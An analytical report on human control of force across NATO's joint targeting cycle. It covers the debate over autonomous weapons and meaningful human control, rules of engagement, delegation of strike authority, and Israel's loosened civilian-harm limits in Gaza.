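# Human control over force across the military targeting cycle

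## The targeting cycle and the dispute over where control lies

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to act against, by what means and to what end. In the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) it follows a written staff procedure, in which intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders may work on a target long before anyone fires at it. Over the past decade or so this procedure has become part of an argument about autonomous weapons. Ekelhof (2018) observes in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that most states and commentators accept that such weapons need some level of human control. They have not agreed whether people should control the weapon, certain of its functions, or each separate attack. Many soldiers and military lawyers hold instead that people control force through the whole targeting process, and that the last seconds before a strike are only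 one part of it.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, treats this as the accepted definition, though with misgivings about the word "autonomous". The definition covers only what happens after activation. It leaves out what people did beforehand, such as choosing the area, studying the enemy and deciding that this weapon suited the task, so two people can agree that a weapon is autonomous and still disagree about whether anyone controls it.

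In this report, engagement means the stage at which a force uses a weapon against a target. The law of armed conflict instead refers to attacks, meaning acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Three legal duties matter most here, all listed by Roorda. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires those responsible to do everything feasible to avoid civilian harm, and in any event to minimise it. Lawyers disagree about who bears these duties when a machine makes the final selection.

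### The six phases

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), usually cited as AJP-3.9, sets out the alliance's targeting procedure. Such doctrine guides commanders and their staffs but does not have the force of law. "Joint" means that land, sea, air and other forces work from the same plan. The document centres on the joint targeting cycle, which has six phases.

| Phase | What people do | What they produce |
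|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance | The commander turns political direction into military objectives and links them to approved categories of target. | A targeting annex to the operation plan |
| 2. Target development | Staff analyse the adversary, identify possible targets, and check them against the intelligence, the law and the commander's aims. | Lists of valid targets, of targets under special restrictions, and of protected objects |
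| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff work out which lawful means, lethal or not, would have the wanted effect, and what unwanted harm might follow. | A draft list of targets in order of priority |
| 4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment | The commander approves the priorities and allots forces to them. | An approved list, which is a formal order to engage |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | The assigned units plan the details and carry out the mission. | Orders to units, such as an air tasking order |
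| 6. Assessment | Staff measure what the action achieved and what else it did. | Advice to engage again, change approach or drop the target |

The advice from phase 6 feeds the next round, which is why NATO calls the process a cycle. Roorda and Ekelhof both stress that phases overlap and sometimes run at the same time, and that staffs return to earlier steps when circumstances change.

NATO spreads the work over three levels of command as well as over time. At the strategic level, the North Atlantic Council, where the member states make political decisions, sets the objectives and limits of an operation. It also approves "target sets", broad categories such as military supply and storage or electric power. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who heads NATO's military operations, turns those decisions into military direction. At the operational level, the commander of a joint task force runs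 the campaign and its targeting cycle. At the tactical level, the component commands for air, land, maritime and special operations forces plan and carry out the missions.

Suppose the enemy keeps shells in a depot outside a town. The Council has approved military supply as a target set but does not know about this depot. Analysts find it, establish what it does and record its position relative to nearby houses. A board under the task force commander validates it as a target. Specialists compare weapons, the commander places the depot on the priority list, and the air component receives the order. An aircrew then flies the mission, and afterwards analysts judge whether the depot still functions. By the time the crew takes off, many people have narrowed down what it may hit and how, but none of them will be looking at the depot when the bomb falls.

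Under the NATO text, calling something a target does not make it lawful to engage. A legal assessment has to come before any engagement, and those carrying out a strike should cancel or suspend it if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. So even in doctrine, some of the judgement a strike requires remains after the earlier phases.

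### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Striking the depot is an example of deliberate targeting, in which a force acts against known targets that it has developed and validated in advance. The force may schedule the strike for a specific time or keep it "on call", with the plan ready but no time set.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets the plan missed, such as a mobile rocket launcher that the staff knew about but did not locate in time, or one that turns up unexpectedly. The staff then has to act within the current operations period, usually the current 24 hours, and often does so by redirecting aircraft or other assets already in use. NATO still calls for unexpected targets to be developed, validated and prioritised. Roorda adds that dynamic targeting, although more reactive and often more hurried, still needs the approval of someone with the authority to order the engagement. The deliberate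 and dynamic methods can also be combined, as when a force plans its on-call targets deliberately but strikes them dynamically, which is the normal practice for such targets.

Roorda also distinguishes between targets that a force's staff has developed individually, such as a particular vehicle at a particular place, and targets that the force has approved only as members of a class, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, but has not yet found. This distinction bears more directly on autonomous weapons. If an autonomous weapon were sent against such a class, it would find and select the individual targets itself, and people would have approved only the class. Much of the dispute is about whether that approval provides enough human control.

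Some uses of force never enter the cycle. NATO states that its targeting procedures do not apply to close combat and do not limit self-defence. It also recognises "combat engagement", a category for offensive action so immediate that neither deliberate nor dynamic targeting is feasible. These uses of force could become more common in a large war. In *Advising Joint Targeting at the Joint Warfare Centre*, Díaz de León (2025), a US Air Force officer who helps NATO headquarters rehearse such a war, expects contested battlefields and degraded surveillance. Forces would then sometimes have to fire without first going through the full targeting process. Díaz de León also notes that decades of air supremacy have raised expectations about the quality of information. The idea that careful preparation provides control fits those decades best, and may fit a war between equals less well.

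### Which doctrine is in force

NATO issued the current text of its joint targeting doctrine, Edition B, version 1, on 9 November 2021, replacing a 2016 edition. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), still labels it "active, Most Current". Ekelhof and Roorda both wrote before this edition appeared, and Roorda used the 2008 edition. The six-phase structure they describe has survived, although NATO has since reworded the title of the first phase, added a chapter on intelligence and defined many more terms.

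The American counterpart is Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of US doctrine dated 25 March 2025, lists it as current, but only holders of a military access card can open the file. Outsiders must rely on an older text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), though they can check its outline against what American officers now learn. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), issued in August, teaches a six-phase cycle that matches NATO's, with small differences in name. Phase 2 is called "Target Development and Prioritization" and phase 6 "Combat Assessment". The syllabus places dynamic targeting inside the cycle, as a quicker sequence for fleeting targets.

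The match is not perfect, as the United States recorded ten reservations to the NATO document. Among other things, it defines a target more narrowly than its allies do, as an entity or object that performs a function for the threat, and it directs its own personnel to follow American doctrine where the two differ. The term "the targeting cycle" therefore covers a set of closely related national practices. These are mostly Western, and evidence about them does not automatically carry over to other armed forces.

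### How the debate came to centre on engagement

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from outside the armed forces. In March 2012 Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the harm weapons cause, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. The following April, its *Killer Robots* (2013) made that ban part of a broader proposal that international law should contain a positive obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control* credits the organisation with the first use of the phrase and describes its rapid spread. In May 2014 delegations from 87 countries met in Geneva for the first talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Meaningful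 human control became a major theme there, and Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks.

The words "individual attacks" specified where control had to exist. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper written in partnership with Article 36, reason from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. They also want safeguards in the design of weapons, in their use and in the accounting afterwards. But they treat the attack as distinct from operational and strategic planning, and they locate the main concern in the use of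 the weapon. The two camps therefore agree that planning matters but disagree over whether good planning can make up for the absence of human judgement in the particular attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, focused on the weapon itself. It defined a weapon's "critical functions" as selecting and attacking targets, and asked whether the weapon could perform them without a human. The report of its 2014 expert meeting records a recognition that humans should keep control over these functions, but less clarity about what would make that control "meaningful". This vocabulary appeals to anyone drafting a prohibition because a weapon's capabilities are much easier to inspect than the quality of a headquarters' planning.

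It also introduced an ambiguity that persists in the discussion. Engineers who write that a weapon "selects" a target usually mean that its sensors and software pick one object out of a scene. Targeting officers may use the same verb for weeks of staff work in phase 2, which does not necessarily end with anyone firing a weapon. A ban on machines that select targets could cover either activity, depending on which meaning the drafters intend.

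Roorda and Ekelhof argue for the rival view, called distributed control here, that many people exercise control over force at many stages of the targeting cycle, rather than one operator at the moment of engagement. A weapon that finds its own target can therefore remain under human control, as long as people have made the important decisions about when, where and against what to use it.

Doctrine is weak evidence of how targeting works in practice, since it describes how NATO wants its staffs to work. Ekelhof also drew on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, but what practitioners decide for themselves may change as software takes over parts of the analysis and the time for each decision shrinks.

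Distributed control could be an accurate description of targeting and still be useless as a rule if it doesn't limit anything. Every strike that a NATO force plans passes through some version of the cycle. If that were enough to count as human control, no weapon the force chose to use could fail the test. Ekelhof does not claim that it is enough, and accepts that careless use of autonomous technology in targeting could cause an unacceptable loss of control. Anyone who defends distributed control on those terms has to be able to identify the stage at which the loss occurs, and a weapon, or a way of using one, that the rule would prohibit.

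## The argument that control is spread across the whole process

The case for distributed control starts with ordinary weapons. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Merel Ekelhof asks how much an F-16 pilot decides when ordered to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and full cloud. The aircraft carries Joint Direct Attack Munitions, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. They are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense, because people choose the coordinates and a pilot releases the bomb.

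Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact aim point, the weather forecast, and the recommended type and number of weapons. It also includes an estimate that harm to civilians will be low as long as the pilot follows the planners' precautions. Staff at the operational level have already checked and approved the compound as a target.

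The mission then follows six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air forces use this sequence for dynamic targeting and also within planned strikes, since conditions can change after take-off.

The pilot finds the compound by following preprogrammed coordinates to the weapon's envelope, the area from which the bomb can reach its target. Fixing the target means confirming that it is the right one. In this weather the pilot would not normally do this by eye, and relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and the validation at headquarters. Tracking the compound takes almost no effort because it is stationary.

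The target step requires weighing the law, the policy limits, the risk to civilians and the danger to friendly forces, which intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander did before the flight. The pilot only loads the coordinates and the course, angle and speed at which the bomb should arrive. The pilot may also have permission to strike without calling back for approval, which Ekelhof describes as not uncommon when the target is out of sight and the risk to civilians is low.

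To engage, the pilot waits for the computer's suggested release time and presses the release switch. The bomb then guides itself to the coordinates. The pilot reports afterwards, but may have seen too little to assess more than whether the bomb hit, and others may have to gather more evidence.

The pilot does not collect intelligence about the compound or analyse the law at any step. The pilot's belief that the strike is lawful depends on trust in the chain of command, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. If a family had taken shelter in the compound after the last intelligence update, the pilot would not know unless somebody radioed the news.

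In Ekelhof's view, the pilot's press of the switch may fall short of an informed and conscious decision, or it may qualify as one because the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and has enough information to trust that the strike is lawful. But Ekelhof thinks this is probably the wrong question, and would rather ask how the military organisation can or cannot ensure control over the critical decisions. The people who set the objectives, approved the compound, estimated the harm and chose the bomb all exercised some of that control. The pilot's part may look minor, but Ekelhof denies that it is negligible. A later journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019), argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

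### The argument in six steps

Ekelhof's example and Roorda's legal reasoning can be combined into one argument, though neither author sets it out in this form:

1. In some routine strikes with ordinary weapons, the person who releases the weapon makes few of the decisions that settle what it hits and whether the strike is lawful.
2. Other people make those decisions, at several stages of the targeting cycle.
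3. Such strikes are nevertheless under human control.
4. The law of armed conflict requires people to use force lawfully. It does not require the weapon to be able to judge what is lawful.
5. Anyone assessing human control should therefore examine the whole cycle, not just the engagement.
6. A weapon that selects its own targets is therefore under sufficient human control if people have made the important decisions elsewhere in the cycle.

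People use "distributed control" for three different claims in this list. Steps 1 and 2 are a factual claim about how armed forces work. Step 5 is advice about method. Step 6 sets a standard, and only that standard would permit or forbid anything. A reader can accept the facts and the advice and still reject the standard.

### What the fieldwork can support

The F-16 mission is an illustration, not the record of a particular strike. Ekelhof reconstructed the aircrew's part mostly from interviews because little has been published on the subject. The target is fixed and approved in advance, expected harm is low, and there is no visibility, so the pilot has about as little to decide as possible. Ekelhof acknowledges that a pilot's role in ensuring legal compliance may be very different in dynamic targeting. But pilots don't always know more in dynamic targeting. A crew may take off with only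 an area to patrol and receive the rest by radio, sometimes without learning what kind of target it is attacking. One realistic case is enough to support the modest wording of step 1, but not a claim about most strikes.

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* draws on wider evidence. Ekelhof interviewed or talked informally to fifty or more practitioners from several countries, including targeting specialists, operators, planners, intelligence officers, weapons specialists, commanders and legal advisers. Talking to people in so many roles, and watching them work in exercises, is a good way to find out who does what. A researcher can compare a lawyer's account of where legal advice enters the process with a planner's account and with doctrine. This approach can also uncover things that doctrine leaves out. For instance, a Pentagon official told Ekelhof that new software generally does not work with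 the department's existing systems, and that regional commands may each develop their own tools.

Interviews and exercises are much weaker evidence of how well the process works. The article gives no figures for how many practitioners held a given view or how often lawyers or analysts stop a bad target. An exercise can show that a legal adviser sits on the targeting board, but not how often commanders take the advice in a war. Some of the numbers are also poorly supported. The estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting comes from one specialist at the Pentagon, and Ekelhof does not vouch for it. The article names one senior interviewee, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan of the Pentagon, but cites others only by their role, which makes their accounts hard to check. The Dutch defence ministry also cleared the material for release.

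The evidence is also mainly Western, and the technical examples are mostly American. Ekelhof left out Chinese and Russian developments for lack of reliable sources. The evidence therefore gives good support to the claim that NATO forces divide targeting decisions among many people, but a force that skips legal review might divide them quite differently.

Ekelhof does cite one study of results. The Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, examined operational data from US drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan. The Center wrote in its 2014 report, which Ekelhof quotes, that reducing civilian casualties "depends on the entire engagement process", including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft. It also found that failure to deal with other factors in the targeting process had increased the risk to civilians, even though the drones had some desirable features.

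This is the best evidence that the earlier stages affect the people on the ground. But human crews operated those drones and released their weapons, so the finding suggests that a human at the moment of engagement is not enough to protect civilians when the rest of the process is poor. It doesn't show whether a good process would protect them without that human, because the data included no strikes without one.

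### Lawful results and capable weapons

Step 4 is Roorda's reply to a common argument against autonomous weapons, that their use must be unlawful because a machine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian or weigh military advantage against civilian lives. Roorda argues that no rule requires the weapon to do either. The duties fall on people, who may meet them by choosing a capable weapon or by restricting where and how they use a limited one. A weapon with little ability to distinguish between targets might be lawful in an area that contains only military ones. Roorda therefore calls the debate over whether robots will ever make these judgements "both speculative and irrelevant".

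Roorda describes the rules as "result oriented", but the result that matters is the one people had good reason to expect. A strike that kills civilians is not necessarily unlawful, and a reckless strike may be unlawful even if it happens to kill nobody. Under the NATO doctrine Roorda quotes, the test is whether those involved took the precautions that were reasonably feasible at the time, not whether their decisions were perfect or look right in hindsight. Neither negligence nor wilful blindness is an excuse.

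This places a heavy burden on whoever sends the weapon. If the weapon cannot assess the situation it meets, someone has to foresee that situation well enough beforehand, including any changes between the decision and the strike. Roorda notes that, paradoxically, a commander may restrict a more sophisticated weapon more tightly because its behaviour is harder to predict, even though it may be able to handle more complex missions.

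Roorda's reasoning is a strong answer to the claim that such weapons are unlawful in themselves. It is less help in deciding whether a particular use is lawful, and Roorda concedes that even human control and many possible restrictions do not guarantee lawful conduct. The conclusion also holds only if the state follows steps similar to NATO's and humans keep making the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. Roorda thinks the concept of meaningful human control adds nothing to existing legal norms and the procedures that implement them. The argument gives no basis to a government that wants human control to exclude weapons or uses that the law already permits.

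Roorda and Ekelhof share a conclusion but disagree about whether targeting centres on one decision. Roorda gives the central place to the last decision before humans lose influence over the violent effects, and treats the planning as preparation for it. Ekelhof doubts that targeting usually has an ultimate decision. For example, when staff develop and approve a target at the operational level, they have not yet considered which weapon to use. On Roorda's account, an investigator would at least know whose judgement to examine first.

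### The wider versions

The best-known label for this idea, the "wider loop", comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by two Dutch government advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and a committee of experts on public international law. The report distinguishes the "narrow loop", in which a weapon selects and engages a target, from the wider loop, which covers the whole targeting process. Its example of a weapon with no human in the narrow loop is the Israeli Harpy, which searches a set area and attacks radar installations that fit its programming. The Harpy's operators know the type of target, the area and the period of the search, but not which radar it will hit. The two bodies considered that people still play a crucial role in the wider loop, because they set those limits and decide to launch. People therefore make the final decision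 to use force earlier, before the weapon selects its target.

The councils wanted any evaluation of control to cover the entire targeting process. In their view, an operator who presses a button when it lights up and knows nothing else does not exercise control. But they also pointed out that soldiers have used weapons without a perfect view of the target since the invention of the catapult.

Taken alone, this test excludes very little. Humans drop out of the wider loop only if a machine runs the whole process, from formulating the military objective to choosing the time and place of the attack. The AIV and its partner thought it unlikely that any state would want such a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, therefore class the Dutch approach as overly permissive. That criticism is fair if the wider loop is considered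 alone, but the councils added conditions. People must make informed and conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, the weapon and its surroundings. Designers must test the weapon in realistic settings, and its users need proper training. Meaningful control ends if people can no longer predict how the weapon will behave. Most of the restriction comes from these conditions, which could apply just as well in a narrow loop.

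The councils' follow-up report of December 2021, published in English as the AIV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), spread control over an even longer period, from design and procurement to use. It said that control should never rest with a single person, and that people should exercise it earlier in the process the more autonomous the weapon is. Yet the councils also urged the Dutch government to pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons because, they argued, these cannot apply the core rules of the law of armed conflict independently. Roorda rejects this kind of reasoning. The councils' possible criteria for regulating other systems include an operator who can watch the weapon remotely and intervene. The councils had done most to popularise the wider loop, but they came to want more control during the engagement itself as well.

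The scope of the proposed ban depends on the definition of fully autonomous weapons. In one place the councils describe them as weapons that select and engage specific targets without human involvement, which would seem to include the Harpy. Elsewhere they refer to weapons that also use machine learning to interpret rules, which might exclude it.

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, takes a similar life-cycle approach in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The essay opens with an imagined strike in which an AI-equipped drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area within fifteen seconds, and requests permission to attack. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

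Trabucco looks for human control in three stages: design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because developers set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour and a planner authorised its use in that area. The stages also affect one another. An operator may respond differently to "95 percent probability enemy" on a screen than to a 5 percent chance of error, so a developer's choice of display can shape a decision made much later.

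The example shows more than the essay draws from it. Somebody must have built or set up the drone so that it could fire without an answer, and an inquiry that looked only at the operator would miss that choice. But the same choice took away the control the operator seemed to have. Including more people in the account explains how the deaths came about, but it does not supply the missing approval. Trabucco does not claim that the three stages together amount to meaningful human control.

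The most systematic version of this argument is Ilse Verdiesen's doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). The thesis divides oversight into a governance layer, a technical layer and a "socio-technical" layer between them, where people and technology meet. It then divides each layer into the periods before, during and after a weapon's deployment, which gives a grid of nine boxes. Verdiesen placed the Dutch armed forces' existing control instruments on the grid, including the mission mandate, the targeting process, rules of engagement and after-action reports, and found a mechanism in every layer for every period.

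A grid like this makes missing instruments easy to notice, but an instrument it lists may still be weak. The mission mandate, for example, fills the governance box for the stage before deployment, but it describes the mission's tasks and contains nothing specific about the use of weapons. To know whether it restrains an autonomous weapon, someone would have to read the mandate and see how commanders applied it.

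Many of these authors worked in the same Dutch circle and read and advised one another, so their agreement is closer to one line of thought than to several separate confirmations. The 2015 advisory report cites Roorda, and Ekelhof attended the committee's meetings as an observer. Roorda thanks Ekelhof for comments, and also Terry Gill, who sat on the committee. In its response to the report, the Dutch government noted that its foreign and defence ministries were financing doctoral research on human control at VU Amsterdam. Ekelhof, whose thesis there became *The Distributed Conduct of War* (2019), acknowledges a commission from both ministries. Verdiesen thanks the Royal Netherlands Army for its support and for allowing independent research. These ties don't make the argument wrong, and people with access to armed forces are often the only ones who can describe them.

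### From where control lies to how much is enough

The advice to study the whole cycle is well supported. Trabucco's drone example shows what an inquiry into the operator alone would miss, and the drone data from Pakistan and Afghanistan suggest that such omissions lead to deaths. Ekelhof also argues that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law.

It is doubtful that anyone disagrees much with this argument. Ekelhof writes that discussions of meaningful human control typically concentrate on the operator and the weapon. Yet Article 36's 2013 criteria, which Trabucco reproduces, already require adequate information for the operator "and others responsible for attack planning". A co-author of later briefing papers on the concept, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, says that those papers covered human control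 "beyond limited engagements", including the systems, processes and doctrines that uphold it. Diplomats may well have lost sight of this, but the concept's originators did not simply overlook planning, and they disagree with Ekelhof mostly about what it can replace.

Step 6 is open to challenge because it depends on step 3, the assumption that the F-16 strike is under human control. Someone who thinks that pressing a switch on a computer's cue is too little control could reject that assumption and conclude that the F-16 strike also falls short. The comparison would then be a reason to change present practice rather than extend it to new weapons.

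Even if the F-16 strike does pass, it differs from the use of a weapon that selects its own targets. Analysts, lawyers and a commander, rather than the pilot, chose the specific compound. When a commander sends a weapon to look for radars of a certain type, nobody at any stage chooses the particular radar. That choice is one of the early decisions that made the F-16 strike seem controlled even though the pilot knew little. The example shows that people far from the trigger can exercise control, but it does not show whether control survives when no person picks the target. Whether it is right to leave that choice to a machine is a separate question. Control may survive if people know the area and the weapon well enough, but a defender then has to say how well, and this cannot be worked out from the fact that control is distributed.

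Ekelhof's blog post accepts that meaningful human control may still help to determine the threshold of acceptable behaviour, provided that those who apply it recognise how armed forces divide their decisions. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* explains how an unacceptable loss of control could occur even with people at every stage. Software that sorts intelligence early in the cycle affects what later staff see, and so limits what they can decide. If armed forces introduce it without thinking through those effects, the commander may still approve each target and the lawyer may still review it, but they will rely on information that neither can properly question. Ekelhof found in 2018 that no state had dealt with these concerns comprehensively, and feared that governments might drop their self-imposed limits altogether in a major war.

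## Political guidance, rules of engagement and delegated authority

Before NATO's targeting cycle begins, the North Atlantic Council has to decide that the alliance will use force. It then sends the military political guidance, which Ekelhof describes as often very broad and vague. But the Council also approves target sets, and a joint force commander who wants to strike anything outside them must first ask for its approval, as Roorda explains.

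### How a limit travels down

Suppose the Council approves military supply as a target set, including the ammunition depot outside the town, but wants the town to keep its electricity. The joint force commander turns this into an objective, such as cutting the flow of shells to the front within two weeks without interrupting civilian power. The staff then write rules that units can follow. These rules might forbid attacks on the power station and require the commander's personal approval for large bombs within 500 metres of it. The order that reaches the aircrew may reflect the Council's concern for the town only by specifying a smaller bomb and a direction of approach.

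Much of this translation happens through rules of engagement, which are orders that state when, where, against whom and with what force troops may act. Human Rights Watch (2026) stresses that these rules must always comply with the laws of war. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* describes how the American version works. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signs standing rules, last updated in 2005, that apply to operations abroad, and each lower set of rules must stay within the limits of the one above it. The four-star commander of a region adapts the standing rules to a particular campaign in a classified appendix to the operations order. Lower headquarters adapt them again, through as many as nine levels, until a soldier receives a pocket-sized card.

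According to the same article, the content of the rules comes from national policy, conditions in the area of operations, and the law of armed conflict. Only the law sets a fixed minimum of restraint. A government fighting insurgents among civilians may tell its troops to hold fire when the law would let them shoot, and may later withdraw that instruction without breaking any law.

In a coalition, a state may also place limits on its own forces, known as national caveats, such as a ban on its aircraft striking inside towns. A caveat binds only the forces of the state that made it, so the coalition commander may still be able to have another country's aircraft strike the same target.

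Staff apply all these limits when they clear individual targets. Ekelhof explains that a place on the joint target list, the master list of known targets within the approved sets, does not mean anyone has selected the target for engagement. Staff still have to check it against the rules of engagement, the caveats and the law. They then present it to a board that typically includes legal and political advisers and national representatives, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it. Staff can lose sight of the purpose behind the limits during this process. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people absorbed in the daily routine may slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

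### Who may approve a strike

Target engagement authority is the power to approve a strike. A force assigns it to a level of command and can raise or lower that level for each operation or type of target. Dynamic targeting also requires this approval, but Roorda notes that units responding to an enemy attack do not need it for each of their own attacks.

CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, drawing on a leaked classified study, reports that commanders needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, for American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. A single objection stopped a strike. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, with no contradictory intelligence, and commanders had to expect minimal civilian casualties.

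Approval at this level takes time. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that military leaders thought the Biden White House was too involved in approving strikes, which made the response too slow for targets that might soon disappear. The delay also restrains the use of force. A president can study only so many files, so the procedure would limit the number of strikes even if none of the seven ever refused.

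A commander who delegates authority can attach conditions. Under the American standing rules of engagement, higher headquarters can release "supplemental measures" to a lower level. These are permissions to use certain weapons or tactics that higher headquarters normally keep for themselves. Roorda writes that the limits on a unit may be very strict or very lenient, depending on how far the commander trusts the unit to comply with the law and the orders.

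Delegation can make it hard to say who decided. On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a suspected drug boat near Venezuela, and a follow-up strike killed survivors of the first. The White House said that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes and that Bradley directed the engagement, according to Axios' *White House defends Hegseth and second strike on boat near Venezuela* (2025). A day after that statement, Hegseth said of "the first couple of strikes" in the campaign that he had chosen to "be the one to make the call", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports. Both accounts could be true, if Hegseth approved the attack on the boat and Bradley decided how to complete it. But a rule that required only the secretary's approval would not show who made the judgement about the survivors.

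Some forces tie the level of approval to the number of civilians a strike is expected to kill. A colonel might be able to approve a strike expected to kill up to five civilians, while a general decides on anything above that. Used this way, the limit determines who decides on a strike but does not ban strikes that exceed it. Raising the limit means that senior commanders review fewer strikes.

A strike far below the ceiling may also violate the legal rule on proportionality. For example, a strike expected to kill one civilian may be unlawful if it would achieve almost nothing. The colonel still has to judge proportionality, and the expected number of deaths is an estimate that may be wrong.

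### Giving the rule to a machine

A rule of engagement might read, "Between midnight and 0600, units may attack enemy tanks east of the river. They may attack other vehicles only if the occupants show hostile intent." In American usage, hostile intent means roughly a threat of imminent force.

Staff can turn most of the first sentence into parameters for a weapon, such as the coordinates of a boundary, a start and end time, and a library of what tanks look like to its sensors. Roorda lists similar limits among the ways to make a weapon's effects more predictable, including a smaller area, a shorter period and target types that do not resemble nearby civilian objects. Engineers can test most of these limits before the weapon leaves the base.

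The parameters are not equally reliable. The weapon needs only a clock and a dependable fix on its own position to stay within limits on time and area, though jamming can deprive it of that fix. A limit on target type also requires its sensors to recognise objects around it. Identifying a target as an enemy is harder still, because both sides may use the same model of tank. Staff can avoid this problem by choosing an area with no friendly tanks in it, but then whether the weapon attacks only enemy tanks depends on staff being right about the area and on no friendly forces driving into it before 0600.

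The second sentence would apply if a pickup drove fast towards a patrol at two in the morning. A soldier may look for a weapon, flash a warning light and watch whether the driver slows down. The soldier may also know that this road is the only way to the hospital. Soldiers misjudge such situations, sometimes fatally, but the rule requires them to judge what these particular people are about to do.

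A programmer could replace hostile intent with criteria a sensor can measure, such as a vehicle that exceeds 60 kilometres an hour, comes within 200 metres and ignores a signal. That test would wrongly flag a frightened driver taking a relative to hospital and miss a parked car whose passenger is directing artillery by telephone. Changing the thresholds reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Whoever sets them has replaced a rule about hostile intent with one about fast vehicles that ignore signals, and has decided which mistakes to tolerate before anyone has seen the vehicle in question.

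More capable software might weigh many of the cues that a soldier uses, perhaps better than the soldier does. Commanders would still find such a judgement harder to check in advance than a line on a map. They would need evidence of how the system behaves across the situations it is likely to meet, including attempts to fool it.

In this example, staff can take the cautious option of leaving the second sentence out of the machine's instructions, so that it attacks only tanks and people decide whether to attack other vehicles. This works because the sentence grants a permission, which a force need not use. Staff cannot avoid a prohibition this way, because the duty remains even if the rule is left out of the software. For example, the law forbids an attack on a tank crew that is clearly surrendering. If the weapon cannot recognise surrender, staff have to confine it to places and times where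 surrender is very unlikely, keep someone in a position to stop it, or use something else.

A ceiling on civilian deaths seems the easiest rule to convert into software because it is already a number. A program can check whether an estimate of 18 deaths is below a limit of 20, but it cannot make the estimate correct, and the check does not show whether the limit was defensible.

### Israel's limits after October 2023

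Israel's conduct in Gaza shows how much can change when a force alters these numbers but not its weapons. The main public evidence is a New York Times investigation published in December 2024. Seven reporters interviewed more than 100 people for it, including senior military officials, according to JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. The details below come from news agencies' and newspapers' summaries of that investigation, so they do not corroborate one another.

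In earlier wars with Hamas, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary, the Israeli air force could carry out some strikes only if it knew that no civilians would be harmed, while in other cases officers could risk killing up to five, and rarely ten. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the military gave mid-ranking officers the authority to strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians might die. According to AAP's *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, the order also allowed the military to attack rank-and-file fighters at home among their relatives.

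The military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger, according to Country News, an Australian paper. This may have mattered as much as the limit of 20 per strike, because a ceiling on each strike does not restrict the number of strikes. Fifty strikes that each endanger 20 civilians put 1,000 people at risk without exceeding that limit. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians.

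According to Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, the military tightened some rules from November 2023 and halved the limit for low-level targets. The limits remained far looser than before the war. If the new limit was ten, it matched what officers had previously risked only rarely.

The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules but said its methods complied with the law, and pointed to Hamas's practice of operating among civilians. A senior officer told the Times that the rules also changed because the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat. Whether a given strike was lawful depends on the target and on what the attackers knew, so the higher ceiling and the reasons for it do not settle the question.

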